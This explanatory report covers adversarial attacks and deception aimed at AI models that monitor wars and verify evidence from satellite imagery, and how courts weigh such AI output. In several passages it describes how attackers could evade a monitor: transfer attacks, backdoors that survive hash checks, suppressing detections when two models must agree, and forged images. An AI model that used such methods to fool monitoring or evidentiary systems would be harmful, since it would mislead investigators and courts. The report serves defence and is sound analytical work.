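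Suppose that someone has altered one image in 10,000, and that a detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of authentic ones. Out of a million images, 100 are altered and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 authentic images, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094

or about 1%. On a balanced test set, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct in practice, it would have to flag only about one authentic image in 10,500.

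The detector's alarms are much more reliable on images that already give cause for suspicion. If one in 20 of the pictures that a warring party submits as evidence were altered, 83% of the alarms on them would be correct. A monitor would therefore do better to run the detector on contested images from interested parties than on everything it downloads.

Unflagged images are also less trustworthy than they seem. In the example, only five of the roughly 990,000 unflagged images are altered, but this assumes that the detector still catches 95% of altered images when the attacker knows about it. If the attacker has tested the alterations against a similar detector and made sure they pass, all 100 altered images will go unflagged.

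A second test can make alarms more reliable if its errors are independent of the first test's. If such a test has the same error rates and re-examines the 10,094 flagged images, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 altered ones and 100 of the 9,999 authentic ones. This raises the share of correct alarms from about 1% to 47%. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, it will confirm every false alarm, and the share will stay at about 1%.

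### Other dates and other sensors

A second image of the same place is often a better check than a second piece of software, because the attacker has to alter both images. Geoawesome recommends comparing a suspect image with earlier and later ones, and with images from other types of sensor and from independent providers.

How a monitor combines the sources determines which attacks it can withstand. Suppose an optical model and a radar model each miss 20% of destroyed buildings and wrongly flag 5% of intact ones, with independent errors. In the last two columns, an attacker fully controls the optical model's output but can't affect the radar.

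| Rule for reporting damage | Missed ruins, no attack | False alarms, no attack | Missed ruins if the attacker hides them from the optical model | False alarms if the attacker fakes damage for the optical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical model alone | 20% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Either model flags it | 4% | 9.75% | 20% | 100% |
| Both models flag it | 36% | 0.25% | 100% | 5% |

Requiring both models to agree protects against false exhibits but makes it easier to suppress an event, since the attacker has to fool only one of them. Accepting a detection from either model makes suppression harder but lets in more false exhibits. A monitor can use the looser rule for triage, so that people see anything either model flags, and the stricter rule when deciding what to put in a finding.

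The weaker source limits the benefit of combining two. At its stricter threshold, the Ukrainian radar map detected 47% of damaged locations, so on its own it would find fewer than half of the damaged sites that an attacker hid from an optical model. It would be least useful for damage too small to show up in 10-metre pixels. When two sources disagree, someone has to examine the images, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which source is wrong and may just reflect a difference in season or viewing angle.

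The calculation also relies on the errors being independent, and whether they are depends on where the attacker intervenes. A colourful pattern on a roof can mislead an optical model but should barely affect radar, which responds to shape, roughness and material. A full-size metal decoy might deceive both. An intruder at one satellite company can't alter radar data that a monitor gets directly from the European Sentinel-1 programme, but an intruder in the monitor's own archive could alter everything stored there. Images from two companies offer little protection if both reached the monitor through the same untrusted source.

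Running two models on the same image provides a weaker form of independence. In transfer tests by Yu and colleagues, attacks reduced the score of the change-detection model they were made for by 88% on average, and the scores of other models by 4%. The largest drop in another model was 27%, and that model used the same encoder as the target. As more developers build on a few pretrained models, two apparently separate systems may well share an encoder. A skilled attacker could also cause a larger drop than the 4% average by using attacks designed to transfer.

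If a single model compares images from two dates, altering one image can also corrupt the model's reading of the other. When Yu and colleagues altered only the later image, the model's score for labelling land in the earlier, untouched one fell by 25% to 58%. Monitors could instead analyse each image separately and then compare the results, so that an altered image can't affect the reading of a clean one. This may reduce ordinary accuracy, since the models combine the two dates to recognise changes better. A simpler precaution is to save the results for pre-war images before a conflict starts. If the model describes an old image differently when it is paired with a new one, an analyst has a reason to examine the new image.

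## What has been observed in wars

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an adversarial example being used against a model that monitors a war or verifies an arms agreement. Jingjie He's 2025 poster for a conference on test-ban monitoring, *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, described attacks on AI satellite analysis as potential and the threat as emerging. The 2026 article by He cites laboratory studies for attacks on models, and its references on the war in Ukraine concern radar interference over Crimea.

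The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack on a damage classifier gives nobody a reason to open the image. Zhang and colleagues, in their RAND report on military AI, write that the time it takes to notice an attack depends on "luck and spot check frequency", or on statistical alerts. Suppose each successful attack had a 5% chance of being discovered. The chance that twenty attacks would all stay hidden would be 36% (0.95²⁰), and it would take 59 attacks for that chance to fall below the usual 5% threshold. If each attack had a 50% chance of being discovered, five would be enough. A strange pattern on a roof remains visible in archived images, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence against the use of painted patterns than against faint changes to image files.

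Even a monitor that noticed a miss would struggle to prove that an attack caused it. It would need the exact file the model received, the version of the model in use that day and evidence of the change, such as an unaltered copy of the image. Without these, the miss would look like an ordinary error. An army that caught someone fooling its models would probably not disclose it.

The deception on public record is of other kinds. Some of it affects sensors, some targets models, and most targets people. Nearly all these cases are public because someone detected the deception, so they can't show how often such deception succeeds.

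### Radar interference over Crimea

In November 2023, interference spoiled the European radar satellite Sentinel-1's images of Sevastopol, the main Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. Naval News' *Russia's Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* (2023) reports that the interference appeared on the morning of 23 November and was much stronger the next evening, when it hid the whole city, including the ships in the harbour. That month, ships in the harbour were broadcasting positions clustered around an airport 8 kilometres to the north, which suggests that something was disrupting satellite navigation. Naval News concluded that the city had a powerful jammer. Satim, a company that analyses radar images, found that satellites using other frequencies seemed unaffected, though the source may have been switched off when they passed.

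The European Space Agency, which runs Sentinel-1, doesn't consider the interference deliberate. Two of its managers explain why in Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* The satellite transmits at 5.405 gigahertz, in a band that ground radars may also use, and those radars often contaminate its images in war zones. If a ground radar is on when the satellite passes, the satellite records the radar's pulses together with the echoes of its own. The radar's pulses appear in the image as a stripe about 250 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide, at right angles to the satellite's path. Armada International thinks the likeliest source was the 96L6, a search radar for Russia's S-400 air-defence missiles, and knew of no Russian ground jammer that covers those frequencies. This doesn't contradict the evidence from the ships, which concerns the jamming of navigation signals.

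Interference can deprive a monitor of an image even when it is unintentional. Dietrich and colleagues' map of damage in Ukraine relies on Sentinel-1 alone, but it compares months of readings, which gives it some protection. A satellite that repeats its track every 12 days supplies seven or eight images in three months, so one image striped by interference would be a small part of the evidence. Regular interference over a heavily defended city, however, could distort most of the images.

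The stripes are easy to see, and they help to locate their source. Janes, a defence publisher, describes a 2021 map made from Sentinel data on which the Swedish navy's coastal radars appear at regular intervals along the shore. A force that jammed the satellite to hide a site would therefore draw attention to the area.

### Painted trucks, tyres and decoys

The paint on some Russian trucks is the closest thing to a documented attack on a model. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two white patterns, one of zebra stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes, which cover most of the vehicle, including its wheels. Pictures of them appeared around the start of June, when Ukrainian drones were hunting supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, software on one type of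 drone may flag possible targets, and an operator then selects one to strike. The paint could save a truck by keeping the software from flagging it, because the operator may then never look at it closely.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks look different from the images a classifier was trained on. Developers would need thousands of pictures of painted trucks to retrain it, and the Russians could then change the pattern. His group's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the weakness to models that rely on very specific features to recognise an object. There is no sign that the stripes, unlike adversarial patches, were optimised to mislead a particular model.

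Nobody outside the two armies knows whether the paint works. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting to new Russian camouflage but gave no details. Newdick notes that people can spot the trucks far more easily than plain green ones, that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, and that infrared cameras may be unaffected. The pattern would probably matter less in satellite images, because a truck 2.5 metres wide spans about eight pixels at 30-centimetre resolution and much of the paintwork would blur together.

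Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. A commercial satellite image from August 2023 shows tyres on the wings of a bomber at Engels air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed the following year that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that find targets by matching images. She said that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Human analysts could still recognise both the bomber and the tyres in the satellite image.

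Russia painted shading on its warships at Sevastopol to break up their outlines, but this does little against radar. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* reports that Satim used radar images and a classifier to identify the types of warship in the harbour. The article puts the classifier's accuracy at over 90%, but the demonstration came from Satim, which sells the classifier.

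Decoys can mislead both people and models. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. A painted outline is convincing only in some images, because it is flat and casts no shadow. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a real tail fin 12 metres high casts a 12-metre shadow, which is 24 pixels long in an image with half-metre pixels. A full-size inflatable aircraft also casts a shadow, so an analyst would need other evidence, such as whether the aircraft ever moves or is refuelled.

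### Chinese military writing on enemy AI

China's army has set out a much broader programme for misleading AI. Singer and Graham describe a May 2025 article in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, which divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once.

Attacks on data include feeding in junk or corrupted examples, and disguising vehicles with coatings and transmitters that can even copy another vehicle's engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points. Attacks on computing power include missile strikes on data centres and large amounts of electromagnetic noise that the enemy's computers must process. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists backdoors and adversarial attacks among the methods.

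The exercises that Singer and Graham describe used simpler means. At the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, one commander set out decoy guns and devices that imitated the signals of real units. The opposing force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as artillery, and the force revealed its own positions by firing at them. When it began to move, the umpires announced that it had already lost more than half of its firing units. An air force drone regiment has also practised telling real targets from fake ones.

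Chinese companies sell equipment for this kind of deception, including an inflatable full-size radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts. Some firms also offer software that automatically builds inputs to fool a model. They market it for testing one's own systems, but it could also help someone prepare an attack.

These sources show what China's army is preparing to do to enemy forces, but not that it has used adversarial examples in combat or against monitors. *PLA Daily* has also warned Chinese commanders against depending too heavily on their own AI, and has called for training officers to overrule its bad advice. A monitor's satellite would record the same inflatable vehicles and false heat signals as an enemy's, so physical decoys are a more immediate concern for monitors than backdoors in their models.

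### Edited maps and misleading photographs

In August 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that copied squares of forest covered a Russian military site near St Petersburg on Yandex Maps, a Russian map service. Images from other providers show buildings and paved ground there. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, calls the edit a poor effort because the same patches of trees repeat across the image. Strick says a less repetitive edit, such as one made with generative AI, could have been harder to spot from the image alone.

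Training a model to resist small perturbations wouldn't help against such an edit, since the buildings are no longer in the model's input. The edit affects everyone who relies on that supplier, but not those who use a different one.

Other countries' sites have disappeared from imagery in the same way. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel, a Dutch air base, showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. Naver Maps, a Korean service, showed copied forest over a military area in Seoul. Google Earth blurs the same area, so comparing the two services would reveal little, but Esri's image archive shows buildings and roads there.

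Genuine pictures can also mislead. *Can satellite imagery still prove war crimes?*, an article on the website Justice Info, argues that states have learned from cases such as the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, after which an international tribunal used American satellite images of prisoners and freshly dug ground as evidence. In October 2016, an attack on a school in Idlib, Syria, killed 22 children and six teachers. Russian television showed drone images of the school with an undamaged roof and no bomb crater, and claimed that Russia had not attacked it.

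Josh Lyons, an image analyst at Human Rights Watch, combined the images with information from people on the ground. He concluded that the Russian air force had dropped a bomb by parachute and that it had exploded about three metres above the ground, which would explain the undamaged roof and the missing crater. The analysis took him a week, and by then the media had moved on to other stories. A model that detects collapsed roofs would probably have classified the school as undamaged, although nobody had altered the image.

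### Forged satellite images of the fighting over Iran

AI-generated images were already widespread when Israel and Iran fought in June 2025. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Israel–Iran* describes how investigators checked reports of damage against satellite images, including two of Tabriz airport taken on 13 and 14 June. When Iran was at war with the United States and Israel in 2026, people forged satellite images too.

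DW's *Fact check* (2026) gives two reasons. AI tools make it easy to add damage to a real Google Earth image, and many satellite companies had restricted public access to sharp images of the region to prevent their use in targeting. The restrictions left the public with fewer genuine images to compare with the fakes.

The best-known forgery came from the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, which posted two images of an American radar in Qatar, supposedly taken before and after an Iranian strike. More than 950,000 people viewed the post, by DW's count. Fact-checkers matched the first image to a Google Earth picture from February 2025, which shows a US naval base in Bahrain. The second was an AI-altered version of the same picture, and a row of cars is parked in identical positions in both. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social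 media*, also found buildings in the second image that were missing from the first, and a hidden watermark called SynthID, which Google's AI tools add to the images they produce.

Iran had hit the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images show the damage. Someone who checked only whether the base was damaged would therefore have confirmed a claim that rested on a forged picture, even though the country and the details of the damage were wrong.

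The table lists other forgeries from the same period, reported by DW, by AFP in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US Iran war disinformation* (published in Dawn), and by Thompson (2026) in *Fact Check* (published on the fact-checking site Lead Stories).

| What the image supposedly showed | What exposed it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Burning oil fields in Qatar | A visible watermark from Google's Gemini, and smoke that looked wrong for a view from orbit | DW |
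| Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery on fire, from an account using the name of the Chinese company MizarVision | Almost identical smoke plumes, and the company's statement that it has no account on X | DW |
| A painted outline of an aircraft in Iran after an air strike | Meaningless coordinates and a SynthID watermark | Dawn |
| A destroyed early-warning radar in Qatar | Real satellite images, in which the radar looks quite different | Thompson |
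| The terminal of Niamey airport in Niger on fire | New images from the satellite company Vantor | Dawn |

Most of these fakes were carelessly made, and investigators could expose them with little more than a genuine picture of the place. DW also ran the image of burning oil fields through detection software, which rated it AI-generated with 73% confidence. DW warned, however, that such tools are known for false positives. The fake showing a strike on a painted aircraft is unusual because it could persuade people that a decoy had worked when there was no evidence of a strike.

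Forged ground-level photographs spread further, because they came through suppliers that newsrooms trusted. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, trace them to SalamPix, an Iranian picture agency. SalamPix supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which passed the pictures to larger agencies. Those agencies supplied customers such as the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, which later admitted using a manipulated image. The Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related pictures from its database after suspecting that AI had altered some of them.

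*Der Spiegel* had received SalamPix material through three agencies, but all three had taken it from Abaca, so they were not independent sources. DW, which had also published SalamPix pictures, receives about 140,000 images a day from agencies, too many for its staff to examine each closely.

Forged video can distort maps of who holds which territory. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated or altered videos to claim the capture of places that Russian forces have not seized.

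### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and describe what they wanted to see there. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) shows several fake fires on and around Kharg Island, the site of an important Iranian oil terminal. The technology site 404 Media generated images of a blast crater in Los Angeles and a crowd of protesters outside Google's offices, according to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*.

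Investigators objected because they use Google Earth to check other people's pictures, as they had done with the forged radar images in March. Brumfiel quotes Evan Hill, a visual investigator at the *Washington Post*, who questioned whether Google had tested the feature for abuse. Google replied that every generated image carried a SynthID watermark, which anyone could check for with Google's tools. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google added that other users did not see generated images in the main Google Earth view. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July while it worked on stronger safeguards.

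Korda wrote that researchers had quickly disproved Google's claim about the watermark, and that few people who come across a picture on social media would check it anyway. The watermark, SynthID, helped fact-checkers expose two of the March forgeries. But it marks only images made with AI tools that use it, so an image without it may still be a forgery. The March forgeries appeared months before the Google Earth feature. Withdrawing the feature made forgery less convenient, but people can still copy a real satellite image and edit it elsewhere.

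### Genuine evidence called fake

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Later verification confirmed it was authentic.

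The accusers needed no software and no knowledge of any model. Their claim was easy to believe because the Iranian state has a long record of lying about its own abuses, and real AI forgeries were circulating at the same time. The victims' families and neighbours had to prove that the deaths were real.

Graves are easier to verify than a brief event because they remain in place. Investigators can compare the layout of a cemetery with other photographs, or look for newly dug ground in satellite images from before and after the burial. They have fewer ways to check a photograph of a person. Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. Their evidence was the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Alimardani and Rigot explain that misspelled English is common on cheap textiles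 in places where people use English as decoration.

Garbled writing also helped expose the SalamPix photographs, so it can reveal a fake or discredit a genuine picture. It is stronger evidence of a fake when the writing should make sense, as the coordinates on a satellite image should. Even then, an investigator would want to find the original file or another picture of the same place.

Doubt can also endanger people during an attack. In June 2025, fake emergency alerts made with AI circulated in Iran alongside official ones, and residents couldn't tell which warnings of bombing were real. Some Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating the deaths until they saw for themselves what the strikes had done.

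### Cheap deception and tailored attacks

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that an enemy trying to hide something from US military models would often do better with ordinary concealment than with an adversarial attack. They reasoned that the attacker needs to know a lot about the model and that it is hard to get the adversarial pattern in front of the sensor.

Their digital test suggests that the second problem is the larger one. Attackers with complete knowledge of a model that classified small photographs reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%. Attackers who had to guess the model's design and collect their own training images still reduced it to 18%. Not knowing the model therefore made little difference, although collecting and labelling images takes work. When the same team printed patterns and filmed them from the air, the attack failed.

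*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that someone who has broken into an AI system can often do more with ordinary hacking than with a calculated perturbation.

The cheap methods seen in wars also let the deceiver check the result. Someone who edits a map or paints a decoy can look at it and judge whether it would convince an analyst, whereas the designer of an adversarial pattern can seldom test it on the monitor's model. If defenders discover an adversarial pattern, Zhang and colleagues expect them to develop countermeasures in days to weeks and install a software update within hours. Such an update can't overcome physical concealment, such as a tarpaulin.

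The RAND study covered only attempts to hide objects and left decoys to future work, so its conclusion doesn't settle whether calculated patterns could cheaply flood a monitor with false alarms.

Low-effort deception usually fails once somebody compares it with independent evidence, as happened with the Yandex map, the *Tehran Times* forgery and the Idlib claim. A tailored attack could avoid that comparison, mainly when a monitor relies on a single model for triage and rarely checks what the model leaves out.

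## How courts and inspectorates weigh evidence processed by AI

Courts, too, compare contested items with independent evidence, but they must also decide whether they may consider an item (its admissibility) and how much it proves (its weight). So far they have mostly dealt with satellite images that people interpreted by eye. The European Space Agency's *Satellite Evidence in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that there are no established legal precedents for images processed by AI.

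### Satellite images at international courts

Satellite images first appeared in international criminal proceedings in the Srebrenica trials. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have since used them to identify roadblocks and bombed buildings. The ICC's judges ask whether an item is relevant, how far it could prove a disputed fact (its probative value), and whether using it would make the trial less fair. They can admit an image and decide its weight later, when they judge the whole case.

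The Leiden Guidelines summarise how international courts have treated digital evidence. Faliq explains in *From Space to the Courtroom* that these courts treat a satellite image as authentic and reliable if an expert or other witness corroborates it. A distorted image isn't necessarily inadmissible, and missing information about how an image was produced doesn't automatically reduce its weight. Faliq notes that the guidelines are based on rulings from before AI and don't address it.

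Her example is super-resolution, in which a model sharpens a cheap, blurry image by adding detail. That detail may look like walls or roofs that no sensor recorded. Without information about the method, a court can't tell which details the satellite captured and which the model added, so the guidelines' tolerance of missing information is much harder to defend for these images.

A satellite image rarely proves a crime by itself. It may show a burnt village but not who burned it or who gave the order. In 2015, the lawyer Patrick Kroker wrote in International Justice Monitor's *Satellite Imagery as Evidence for International Crimes* that the obstacles to using such images at the ICC included the lack of an accepted forensic standard and judges' unfamiliarity with the analysis. The ESA project's findings suggest that progress has been slow. Comparing before-and-after images by eye was still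 the most common method in court, and image processing was the weakest step between collecting evidence and presenting it.

Courts also depend on private companies for most of the satellite images. Kannegieter, in *Privacy and Veracity Implications of the Use of Satellite Imagery*, notes that no independent body checks the images' accuracy, and that the ten leading companies on a 2019 list were all based in the United States or closely allied countries. She proposes a United Nations body that would compare images from different companies and dates. This could expose a company that had edited its images, but the body would also have to examine the AI models to find errors in their output.

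### What the Berkeley Protocol asks of investigators

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is a manual for people who collect evidence from the internet. The UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, first released it in 2020. Courts don't have to follow it, but an investigator who has followed it can show a judge how they found, saved and checked each item.

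The protocol divides the work into searching, a first assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. An investigator who collects a video should also save its web address, the page's source code, any embedded data such as a time or location, and the surrounding posts. The record should include who collected the file, when they collected it, and a hash, which is a value calculated from the file's contents that can reveal later changes. The investigator then keeps the original untouched and works on a copy.

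To verify a video, an investigator looks into who posted it and whether that person could have filmed it, checks the file for signs of editing, and compares landmarks, weather and shadows with the claimed place and time. These checks are independent, so inconsistent shadows may still expose a forgery whose embedded data looks authentic.

The protocol predates today's AI models, but its documentation rules can apply to them too. An investigator who used a detector to search an archive could record the detector's version, its confidence threshold and the exact files it received. They would also need to record the scores of files that ranked too low for anyone to watch, because without those scores nobody could later tell whether an important video had fallen just below the threshold.

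### What hashes, signatures and custody records prove

If someone changes a single pixel in a file, its hash changes completely. A matching hash therefore shows that the file in court is the same as the file the investigator hashed, but not whether anyone had changed it before then. If someone edited a video before posting it, the archive will preserve the edited version.

Digital signatures and custody records each give limited information about a file. Signatures, which protect safeguards footage, can also link a file to a camera owner or satellite operator. A custody record lists who has held the file, when, and what they did with it.

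| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash made at collection | The file hasn't changed since then | Earlier edits, a false description or a staged scene |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | A stolen key, changes before signing or a staged scene |
| Custody record | Who handled the file and what they did | Secret access or false entries |
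| Hashes of the model, its settings and its input | Whether someone repeating the analysis is using the same files | A backdoor already in the model or a perturbation already in the image |

An authentic photograph can still mislead if someone has altered the scene or made a false claim about what it shows. A camera that digitally signs its images will produce a valid signature for a picture of an inflatable tank. A perfect custody record for the Russian drone images of the school in Idlib would have confirmed that they were genuine, but it would not have corrected the false claim that went with them.

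A compromised model can also misread an authentic image. Suppose a satellite operator signs an image of a ruined village, and the file reaches the monitor unchanged. The monitor's model contains a backdoor that makes it ignore buildings near a certain pattern, and the pattern is on the ground. Every hash still matches, because the attacker planted the backdoor before anyone hashed the model. An opposing expert who reruns the model will get the same wrong answer. A person who looks at the image, or a model from an unrelated source, is much more likely to find the error.

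Hashes are more useful against someone who changes an image on its way to the monitor. The monitor can ask the satellite operator for a second copy by another route and compare the hashes. A mismatch gives the analyst a reason to compare the pixels, but it doesn't prove an attack, since the operator may have processed the second copy with newer software.

Most war photographs have no signature from the camera, and social media platforms often remove embedded data and recompress files. Courts therefore can't treat missing provenance data as evidence of forgery, or they would reject many genuine pictures taken on ordinary phones, such as the Minab photograph that critics wrongly called AI-generated.

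### A draft American rule on AI evidence

American federal courts have the most detailed draft rule in this area, though it would not bind international courts. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 already requires a reliable method when an expert witness relies on AI. The draft rule is meant for cases where someone who merely ran a model presents its output without knowing how the model works, and a lawyer can't cross-examine the model.

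Under the draft Rule 707, a party offering AI output would have to show that it helps the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

An earlier version covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commentators thought too broad. Commentators disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary, since validation tests might be enough to prove that a system works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

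In May 2026 the committee revised draft Rule 707 but didn't recommend adopting it. The standing committee above it agreed in June to return the rule for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether Rule 707 and a separate draft rule, 901(c), are needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* urged the committee to consider how workable the rules would be for companies and people in litigation.

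For adversarial attacks, the draft's most important requirement is that the method be applied reliably to the facts of the case. An expert would need to give the model's general error rate and also explain how the image reached the model and what tests could have revealed tampering.

The committee treats unreliable AI output and hard-to-detect deepfakes as separate problems, but an adversarial example has features of both. The image may show a real place and everyone may know that AI analysed it, but the output is wrong because someone tampered with the input. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a similar problem with the existing rule, which critics say confuses authentication with reliability. A court could accept that an image is authentic and still have good reason to doubt what the model reported about it.

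### Two settings of the same model

The ESA project with the University of Strathclyde looked for a way to show a court any disagreements about AI output. Seonaid Rapach, the doctoral researcher who led it, first reviewed 547 detailed indicators that the UN uses to monitor human rights. Satellites could help with 50 of them, including some on housing, water and the right to life.

Her team then adapted "hot-tubbing", in which opposing experts give evidence together and, in some courts, must jointly set out what they agree and disagree about. The team ran one AI model in two configurations, a "prosecution" version that avoided false positives and a "defence" version that avoided false negatives. The method gives the most weight to classifications on which both versions agree and marks the rest for closer examination.

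For a case study, the team chose a pretrained model that finds disturbed forest in Sentinel-2 images. They planned to steer it by adjusting the parts of the network that most influenced its output. This avoids training a new model for each side and lets another expert repeat the analysis.

Changing a detection threshold is simpler than steering a network, but it shows how the approach can help. The Ukrainian radar map's two thresholds, with precision of 90% and 67% and recall of 47% and 85%, would divide the results for every 1,000 damaged locations roughly as follows:

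| Result | Damaged locations | Undamaged locations |
|---|---|---|
| Both settings report damage | 470 | 52 |
| Only the looser setting reports damage | 380 | 367 |
| Neither setting reports damage | 150 | Not calculable from these figures |

When both settings detect damage, the result is correct nine times out of ten. When their results differ, damage is about as likely as not, so an expert should examine those places. But even without an attack, both settings miss the same 150 damaged locations.

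The method was not designed to resist an attacker. Both configurations use the same network and the same image, so a strong perturbation could cause errors in both. Both would then classify a ruined building as undamaged, and the court might give the wrong answer extra weight because the two results agree. Two models with different designs, training data and images would provide a better check, though they would cost more.

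### How possible tampering changes the weight of an output

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = chance of this output if the event happened / chance of this output if it did not

Suppose a model detects 90% of real events and raises a false alarm in 1% of cases without one. A positive output then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, meaning it multiplies the prior odds that an event occurred by 90. International judges don't normally put numbers on evidence this way, but the calculation can show how quickly a small risk of tampering weakens that evidence.

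Let f be the chance that an attacker forced a positive output regardless of what happened. If there was no attack, the model has its usual error rates. The ratio becomes

[f + (1 − f) × 0.90] / [f + (1 − f) × 0.01]

A 1% chance of a forced output reduces the ratio to 0.901 / 0.0199, or about 45. A 5% chance reduces it to 0.905 / 0.0595, or about 15. The ratio falls sharply because false alarms were rare before, so even a 1% chance of a forced output almost doubles the chance of a positive output when nothing happened.

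A negative output is evidence that an event did not happen, but the evidence is weaker if someone may have attacked the model. Without an attack, the model gives a negative output for 99% of non-events and 10% of real events, so a negative output is 0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9 times as likely if no event happened. If there is a 50% chance that someone would have hidden a real event from the model, the chance of a negative output after a real event rises to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.55, and the ratio falls to 0.99 / 0.55 = 1.8.

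| Model's output and risk of tampering | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the event, starting from 50% | Probability of the event, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no tampering | 90 for the event | 98.9% | 47.6% |
| Positive, 1% chance it was forced | 45 for the event | 97.8% | 31.4% |
| Positive, 5% chance it was forced | 15 for the event | 93.8% | 13.3% |
| Negative, no tampering | 9.9 against the event | 9.2% | 0.10% |
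| Negative, 50% chance of suppression | 1.8 against the event | 35.7% | 0.56% |

A more accurate model strengthens the evidence only up to a point. If there is a 5% chance that someone forced the positive output, even a model that never makes an ordinary mistake has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.05 = 20. Securing the image and the model would then help more than raising accuracy.

The risk f may be very small for an image received directly from a satellite operator and larger for a video from one of the armies. Custody records can help an expert justify a low estimate, but nobody can calculate f from ordinary accuracy tests. A cautious expert could give the court a range and explain which facts would raise or lower the risk.

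A second model may strengthen the evidence less than it appears to. Two independent models that each have a likelihood ratio of 90 have a combined ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100. But if there is a 1% chance that one attacker forced both results, the combined ratio is only about 80, which is less than one model would provide if nobody could tamper with it. A witness whose account had a ratio of 10 could add more, provided the attacker had no influence over the witness.

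### Letting the defence examine the model

An accused person may need much more than a list of the model's results. A defence expert would want to know what data the model was trained on, its thresholds and its error rates for similar places, and to test whether small changes to the input reverse its output. Full white-box access would make those tests much stronger.

But publishing the model would help anyone trying to mislead it, including members of the accused's own army if the war is still going on. Attacks developed on other models can also work on this one, so disclosure may do less harm than the owner claims, though it would still do some.

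In 2008, ICC judges suspended the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, because he couldn't get a fair trial. Prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents under confidentiality agreements and couldn't disclose them to the defence. The judges lifted the suspension later that year, after the providers agreed to let the judges see the documents. A monitoring organisation that lent prosecutors an AI model on condition that they keep it secret could create a similar problem.

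One compromise is to let a defence expert examine the model in a secure room, under a court order that forbids copying or publishing it. In *State v. Pickett* in 2021, an American appeals court ordered this kind of access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program. For an image model, the expert would also need the weights, the relevant training information and enough computing power to run attacks.

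Alternatively, the court could appoint an independent expert to run tests that the defence requests and report the results. Fewer people would see the model, but the defence would have to trust the expert and describe its strategy in advance. Kannegieter suggests that ICC judges first examine sensitive satellite images in private. That could protect people's privacy, but judges couldn't find a backdoor in a model by looking through millions of weights.

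A monitor could also freeze the version of the model used in the case, give the defence access to it, and use a newly trained version for current work. This would only partly protect the new version, because attacks developed against the frozen one might also work on it. Providing ordinary error rates without access to the model would reveal less to attackers, but the defence could not test the model on the disputed image.

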